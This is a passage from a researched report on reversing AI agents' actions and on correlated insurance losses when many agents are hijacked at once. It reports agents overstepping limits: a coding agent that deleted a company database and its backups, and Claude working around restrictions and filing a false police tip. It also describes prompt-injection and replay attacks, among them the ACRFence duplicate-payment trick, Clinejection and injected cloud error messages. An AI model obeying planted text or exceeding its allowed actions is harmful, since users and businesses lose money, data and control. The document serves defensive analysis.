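*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. In its example, a system books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, and pays any cancellation fees. It cancels in reverse order because later bookings may depend on earlier ones.

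For Maya, a saga would send the client a correction, move the meeting back and cancel the flight. The client would still have read two emails instead of one, and if the airline charged $100 to cancel, Maya's firm would lose that money. This is compensation because some difference remains. A saga also normally starts when a step fails, and none of Maya's did. The airline, the calendar and the email program all carried out the agent's requests, so somebody would have to notice the wrong date before the saga could start.

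Chang and Geng tested their system, SagaLLM, on planning problems, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade it. SagaLLM adds separate agents to check such rules. The tests provide some evidence about planning, but they didn't involve reversing real transactions, such as getting a refund from an airline.

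*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a setting where software can reverse most steps. STRATUS is an agent system that repairs faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempt, it records the cloud system's state and scores how serious the fault is, using alerts, breaches of service guarantees and lost capacity. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score rises, a separate undo program reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. For example, a bad software update might raise the score from 15 to 30, and undoing the update would return it to 15.

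Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo an attempt before retrying. It solved only two with a single attempt, and three when it could retry without undoing the previous attempt. The sample is small and the model is old, but the difference is large. The results on a second benchmark are less convincing: STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected software.

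STRATUS also depends on conditions that an office can't easily meet. It assumes that each undo restores the earlier state exactly, and it locks the system so that only one agent can change it at a time. The lock keeps one agent's undo from erasing another's later work, as happened with Tom's 30 suppliers. Maya's firm couldn't realistically lock its staff out of their shared files whenever an agent was working.

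### Holds

A hold keeps an action from taking effect until a waiting period ends. Card payments have one built in, because a shop can cancel an order after authorization and before any money moves. GoEx holds database changes in a similar way. The database prepares the agent's change but doesn't make it permanent until the user accepts it. If she rejects it, the database returns to its earlier state. Other users may have to wait until she decides.

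For email, the hold has to last long enough for someone to look. Suppose Maya's email program holds each message for ten minutes and she checks the outbox every two hours. If messages arrive there at random times, the share she sees before they leave is:

10 minutes ÷ 120 minutes ≈ 8%

A two-hour hold would let Maya see every message before it went out, but it would also delay every reply to a client by two hours unless she released it sooner. A hold can also end when a condition is met, so Maya's email might wait until she had confirmed the date. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes this option in a design for controlling company agents, though the full system still needs testing on a live agent benchmark.

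Holds suit the actions that snapshots and sagas handle worst. For example, if planted text makes the agent email the firm's client list to a stranger, the firm can prevent the leak by deleting the message while it is still in the outbox.

### Gates

Before an agent acts, a gate checks whether the action can be undone. STRATUS has a simple gate that rejects destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

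*POLAR* uses its reversibility scores to decide which actions to block. It looks up each proposed action in a human-written catalogue of what could reverse it. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8. Suppose the calendar change scores 1, the flight 0.85 because of the cancellation fee, and the email 0. The agent could buy the flight and move the meeting, but it could never email the client, even if the email had the right date.

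That restriction can make agents worse at their tasks. The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had done best without the gate got worse, with one falling from 0.66 to 0.54. On the shop's tasks, five of the six models did worse. A likely reason is that a capable agent makes fewer mistakes for the gate to stop, so more of the refusals block correct actions. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

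### When an undo repeats the action

Restoring an agent without restoring the world can make things worse than leaving both alone. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent creates a reference number and makes the transfer.
2. The agent asks Bob's own service to confirm receipt, and the service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
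3. The agent's software restores it to a point just before the transfer, so it has no memory of having paid.
4. The agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate transfer, and Bob has $1,000.

In tests with a simulated bank, restoring the agent led to a duplicate payment in all ten trials, compared with none in ten trials without the restore. The researchers also restored an agent to a point just after it had received a manager's single-use approval, and the agent used the approval again for a different deletion. The server accepted the reused approval both times when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected it when it kept a list of used approvals.

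Their proposed defence keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log and blocks repeats that don't match the original intent. They haven't tested this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be fooled.

Duplicates also happen without an attacker. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Two small models completed 83.5% of the tasks in normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that just tried again duplicated the action in 53% of runs.

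The usual remedy is to attach the same reference number to every attempt, so that the service can recognise a repeat. On the three tasks where the service supported this, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Half of the 12 tasks used services with no protection against duplicates. Bob's trick shows that the reference number must not be lost in the restore, so ordinary software, rather than the model, should create and store it.

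Developers can't assume that the frameworks they use to build agents will prevent repeated actions. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike when an agent resumed after an interruption. In CrewAI, a restored agent repeated completed work, contrary to the documentation. LangGraph avoided repeats after a pause for human approval, but not after a crash. Khan also had several processes resume from the same approval at once. In most tests, every process carried out the approved action, so an agent could buy several flights after Maya approved one.

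### When the agent controls its own recovery

The reliability of a compensating step depends on who or what wrote it. If GoEx has no reversal on record for an action, it has the language model write one. Patil and colleagues accept that this comes with no guarantee, and say their philosophy is to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once" before the software records whether the reversal worked. Even one failure is too many if the action leaked a client list.

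GoEx can try out a reversal in an isolated copy first, but the model also writes the test, so one misunderstanding can affect the action, the reversal and the check. Suppose Maya has another flight to Chicago next month and the agent confuses the two bookings. It could cancel the wrong one, confirm that a booking has disappeared, and report success. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM's compensating steps also come from a language model. GoEx also lets developers supply reversals they have checked themselves, which is safer.

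Backups fail in a similar way if the agent can delete them. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database along with the backups stored on the same volume. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent lacks the credentials to delete or overwrite it. This matters more when the agent is hijacked, because an attacker may target the backups first.

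### Honest errors and hijacks

SagaLLM, STRATUS, *POLAR*, AgentRewind and UndoBench all deal with mistakes or faults, and none of their main tests includes an attacker. Zheng and colleagues include attackers, but theirs abuse the restore function instead of planting instructions for the agent to read. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) similarly says earlier research lacks a comprehensive security analysis of checkpoints and rollback.

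An undo system that works well on an agent's own mistakes may not work as well when the agent has been hijacked. AgentRewind relies on the agent to decide when to rewind, and an agent that has obeyed planted text may not notice anything wrong. If it rewound only to a point after it had read the text, the text would still be in its context. If it went back further, it might open the same page again. Its note to itself could also repeat the attacker's instruction. It would be safer for a person or a separate program to choose the snapshot and block the page.

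An attacker can also choose actions that the undo system doesn't cover. AgentRewind's 87.8% comes from tasks in which nearly everything that mattered was a file in one folder. An attacker who knew this would have the agent send the files somewhere else, which restoring the folder wouldn't undo.

### Who notices?

None of these systems can undo an action until a person or program detects that it was wrong. In AgentRewind's tests, a checking program reported which requirement the agent had failed. STRATUS used alerts and error messages. Maya's agent gets no such signal when it emails the wrong date to a client.

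Cardholders get a statement that lists every charge, and they have a reason to read it because the money is theirs. An agent's actions are scattered across sent mail, calendars, file histories and other companies' websites, and the person harmed may never have heard of the agent.

Even an AI company can be slow to notice what its own model has done. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. These were not hijacks. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact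 as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

An undo system helps only if its time limit is longer than the time people take to notice a problem. A cardholder who finds a strange charge after two months can usually still dispute it, because Visa gives issuers 120 days. A ten-minute hold on an email would have ended long before then. A snapshot from two months earlier might still exist, but restoring it could erase two months of other people's work.

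Agents could have something like a card statement. Patil and colleagues suggest that agents identify themselves to the services they use, so that a service can trace and perhaps reverse everything an agent did in one session. Maya's firm could also send her a daily list of the emails her agent sent and the bookings and payments it made, without the hundreds of routine steps. The list would have to come from the email server and the bank, since a hijacked agent could leave its worst action out of its own report.

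## Do hijacked agents cause losses one at a time or all at once?

A daily list might help Maya catch a bad payment by her own agent, but it wouldn't show her that the same planted text had hijacked thousands of other agents that morning. A bank, insurer or AI company that promises to cover such losses has to know both the average loss per agent and how many agents could fail together.

### Why the average isn't enough

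Suppose an insurer covers a million agents. Each month, each agent has a 0.05% chance of a hijack that costs $200. The expected total is:

1,000,000 × 0.0005 × $200 = $100,000

How far a real month strays from $100,000 depends on whether the hijacks are related. With *n* agents, a loss of *L* per hijack and a probability *p* of a hijack, the variance of the total is

*nL*²*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

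Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents. It is 0 if a hijack of one makes a hijack of the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far a month typically is from the average.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | A pattern of losses that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,500 | Nearly every month costs between $85,000 and $115,000 |
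| 0.01 | $447,000 | No losses in 20 months out of 21, and $2.1 million in the other |
| 1 | $4.5 million | No losses in 1,999 months out of 2,000, and $200 million in the other |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between hijackings has a large effect on the total, because a million agents form about 500 billion pairs. At that correlation, once one agent has been hijacked, the chance that any given other agent has been hijacked in the same month is about 1.05% instead of 0.05%.

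If the insurer charges 15 cents per agent, it collects $150,000 a month. If losses are independent, that is 11 standard deviations above the expected cost, so the insurer would practically never lose money. If all the agents fail together, the premium is still higher than the average loss, but the insurer could owe $200 million at any time and would collect only $18 million in ten years.

Taking on more customers doesn't solve this. With ten million agents, the standard deviation falls from 4.5% of the expected loss to 1.4% if losses are independent, but stays at about 450% if their correlation is 0.01. Past experience is also less useful, because an insurer could go decades without a claim and conclude that the cover costs almost nothing to provide.

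### When card losses came all at once

Card fraud sometimes comes in bursts too. In 2012 and 2013, hackers broke into companies that process prepaid debit cards, raised the balances on a few accounts and removed the withdrawal limits. Crews around the world copied the card data onto magnetic stripes and withdrew money from cash machines. According to *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, the larger attack took about $40 million from Bank of Muscat, in Oman, in roughly ten hours. The crews made about 36,000 withdrawals in 24 countries, an average of about one per second.

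The New York crew made 2,904 of those withdrawals, worth $2.4 million, with cards that all carried the same account number (Carrier Management, 2013). With the limits gone, the crews could keep withdrawing money until somebody shut the cards down. RAKBANK, the United Arab Emirates bank hit by the smaller attack, said none of its customers lost money (*The National's Eight charged in US over $45 million cyber crime*).

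In November 2016, criminals attacked Tesco Bank, using an algorithm to generate working debit card numbers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA fine Tesco Bank £16.4 million for failures in 2016 cyber-attack* (2018). The attack affected 8,261 of the bank's 131,000 personal current accounts. The bank stopped many of the payments and suspended online debit card purchases, but customers could still use cash machines and pay by chip and PIN. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, said the criminals took £2.26 million over 48 hours. It fined the bank £16.4 million because the attack was largely avoidable and the bank had received a specific warning.

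A breach at a large merchant exposes far more cards, but issuers have more time to respond. In late 2013, hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target over roughly three weeks. Banks could limit the fraud by replacing cards, which cost more than $200 million.

| Event | Duration | Size | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAKBANK, December 2012 | Within a day | $5 million | Shutting down the cards |
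| Bank of Muscat, February 2013 | About 10 hours | $40 million | Shutting down the cards |
| Tesco Bank, November 2016 | 48 hours | £2.26 million | Blocking payments and closing the online channel |
| Target, late 2013 | About three weeks | 40 million card numbers | Replacing cards |

These events were serious for the companies involved but small for the card system. The $40 million stolen from Bank of Muscat is about 0.1% of the $33.41 billion that card systems lost worldwide in 2024. Each cash-out hit one issuer and one processor, and the criminals needed crews on the street to collect the money. An attack on AI agents would need no crews and could reach the customers of many banks at once.

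### Why many agents could fail together

Most agents run on a handful of models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of business deployments. An attack that works on one company's agent may therefore work on thousands of others that use the same model.

An attack that works on one model can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition with 464 participants and 13 models. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide the attack from the user. The researchers retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker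 model, had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that hijacked DeepSeek-R1.

This suggests that better models could reduce the average loss without reducing the worst case. Suppose new training blocks 99 of every 100 attacks, but the one that still works can hijack every model. Hijacks would become much rarer, but those that remain would be more likely to come all at once. The evidence is limited, since 44 attacks is a small sample. Competitors could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

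Some attacks also work across different tasks. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks written by software could work on new tasks and subject areas. But attacks developed on small open models didn't work on frontier models such as GPT-5. A criminal may therefore have to develop attacks on a frontier model, though anyone can buy access to one.

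Agents also share sources of information. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's servers were sending error messages containing instructions for AI agents that used its official command-line tool. The agents were told to send back the user's login name, the address of the project's code and their own instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. But the messages apparently came from the company's real servers, so restricting agents to trusted suppliers wouldn't have blocked them.

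### From one hijacked agent to 4,000 computers

A criminal can harm many people by hijacking a single agent if that agent has access to software that thousands of people install.

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, a popular coding tool, set up an AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan showed that text planted in a report's title could let an attacker reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions. He reported the problem on January 1, 2026, but got no useful reply. Cline removed the agent on February 9, after he published his findings.

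Cline also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used a credential that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The company took about eight hours to replace it. By then it had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). That account traces the stolen credential to text planted in a bug report. The researcher considers this the most obvious route but hasn't confirmed it.

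The damage was limited because the unauthorised version only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on people's computers. Cline says this version delivered no malicious code and that Cline's more widely used code editor extensions were unaffected. A thief could have used the same access to steal passwords from every computer that installed the program.

### Why most agents might not fail together

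The competition results overstate how easily one text could hijack everyone's agents. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the agent's conversation and told them exactly which action to cause, so they could adapt each attack to its scenario. Someone who plants a single text on a public web page doesn't know what each visiting agent is doing or which tools it has. Even the most widely successful template had a recorded success in only 21 of the 41 scenarios, and the next best in only eight. The methods that worked best on coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best on agents operating a screen.

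Two agents with the same model and the same task may also respond differently. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If the same attack worked on half of a million agents, the combined loss would still be $100 million.

Companies also set up their agents differently. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that defensive instructions were the most effective single protection it tried. An agent with those instructions may resist a text that hijacks another agent on the same model. Permissions matter too, since an agent without a payment tool can't buy gift cards, whatever it reads.

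These differences can make a mass attack much smaller. Suppose a planted text reaches 100,000 of the million agents before anyone removes it. If 30% of those agents can make payments and half of them obey, 15,000 agents lose $200 each. The total is $3 million, far below $200 million but still 30 times the expected monthly loss. All these shares are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

AI companies can also respond to a mass attack faster than card issuers, which have to post a new card to each customer. An AI company can change a model or a filter for everyone at once, and new versions can resist old attacks much better. In the competition's repeat tests, attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

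But a company can't respond to an attack it hasn't noticed, and many of these attacks are hidden from the user. Cline had a detailed warning and still took 39 days to act. Central control is also a risk, because a faulty update can reach every agent as quickly as a fix.

Specialists quoted in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* considered widespread catastrophic losses from AI unlikely in the near term, partly because many companies still used agents only in limited or experimental ways. That reason will weaken as more companies give agents access to money and data.

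### How insurers have responded

Much of the existing cover is accidental. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, such as cyber and professional liability insurance. It is uncertain whether those policies would pay for a hijack. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a cyber policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer, and it is unclear whether planted text counts. The insurer could argue that the customer gave the agent its access, much as a bank could argue that Maya gave her agent the card.

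Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims. Since January 2026, a standard form has let US insurers sell general liability policies that don't cover certain injury and damage claims caused by generative AI, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several other types of policy.

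Others sell dedicated cover. Armilla launched an AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit of the customer's agents. These policies may suit a company worried about a single bad incident, but a limit on each policy doesn't cap the insurer's total loss. If one attack caused 1,000 customers to claim $5 million each, every claim would be well within the limit, but the insurer would owe $5 billion in total.

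Insurers are trying to exclude AI incidents that hit many policyholders at once. Chubb covers some AI incidents but not these, according to FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026*. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. A customer with such a policy could be covered if an attacker hijacked only its agent, but not if the same attack worked on everyone's. The insurer would need detailed logs to tell whether the model or the customer's settings were at fault.

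Leung and colleagues reviewed 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offered to cover the combined losses of many insurers' customers. They judge that ordinary insurance can't cover a failure at a major model provider because the losses wouldn't be independent, the possible total has no clear limit, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover it. Their review relies on public descriptions, so private contracts may offer more.

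To set limits on their total exposure, insurers need to estimate how many customers depend on each AI model and what one failure could cost, which the industry calls accumulation modelling. It is well established for hurricanes, where insurers can study past storms and map the buildings in their path. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that existing methods are hard to apply to AI because a failure can spread quickly across industries and countries. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, also calls for new methods.

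Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which a disaster does about $100 billion in direct damage, and the economy then loses trillions as insurers withdraw. The scenario is not a forecast, and it covers far more than hijacked agents. The lead author works for AIUC, which would profit from more demand for AI insurance, as critics cited by Rosanes have noted. But the concern about correlated losses doesn't depend on their figures, and insurers that don't sell specialist AI cover share it. Chubb, for example, warns its customers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic".

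For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US government backstop, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. Investors could also take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a defined event. Leung and colleagues think these bonds haven't appeared because nobody has agreed on which event should trigger payment. A provider's outage is easy to observe, but a hijacking attack could cause large losses while the model stayed online.

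### What could limit a common failure

A spending limit reduces the worst-case loss. If each of the million agents can spend only $20 a month without approval, the most they can lose through payments falls from $200 million to $20 million. The limit can fail if attackers remove it first, as the hackers did in the cash-machine attacks. A bank or wallet provider should therefore enforce the limit on a system that the agent can't change.

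A rate limit gives people time to notice an attack. Bank of Muscat lost about $4 million an hour, so stopping the withdrawals after one hour instead of ten would have saved about $36 million. For agents, the limit has to apply to the whole group, because a limit of one payment an hour for each agent would still let a million agents make a million payments an hour. If the group could send at most $500,000 an hour to payees the agents had never used before, and someone stopped them after four hours, the loss from those payments would be at most $2 million. However, legitimate payments to a popular new shop could also reach that limit on a busy day.

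Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is bad. If a provider first gives a new version to 1% of the million agents, 10,000 are at risk, and the maximum loss at $200 each is $2 million. Cline later used a gradual rollout when it moved 11 million users to new software. A staged release doesn't help against a planted web page that can hijack the version everyone already has, and it delays the fix. Providers may need to release security fixes faster than new features.

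Using several models gives limited protection because attacks can transfer between them. Suppose half the agents use one model and half use a weaker one. If attacks never transferred, each could reach only half the agents. But if an attack on the stronger model had a 60% chance of also working on the weaker one, which is within the range Dziemian and colleagues found, most successful attacks on the stronger model would threaten all the agents. The agents using the weaker model would also be easier to hijack. A simple payment rule that doesn't depend on the text an agent reads, such as a list of approved payees, is more likely to hold when the model fails.

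The last protection is a way to stop many agents at once. Card issuers can cancel a batch of numbers, and Tesco Bank could close its online channel. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers help develop similar "circuit-breakers" for agents. Someone would have to watch payments across many customers. Maya would see only one strange $200 charge, but a card network or agent provider might see 10,000 payments to the same new account. Competing providers would also need to share warnings, because an attack that works on one company's model may soon reach another's.

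A false alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If stopping all the agents for an hour cost $500,000 in a false alarm and saved $10 million in a real attack, stopping them would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack was above about 4.8%. An issuer makes the same calculation, with much smaller sums, when it decides whether to refuse a card payment. The operator could lower the cost of a false alarm by stopping only payments to new payees and letting the agents continue their other work.

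None of these measures can get stolen data back, so companies also have to restrict in advance how many files each agent can open and where it can send them.
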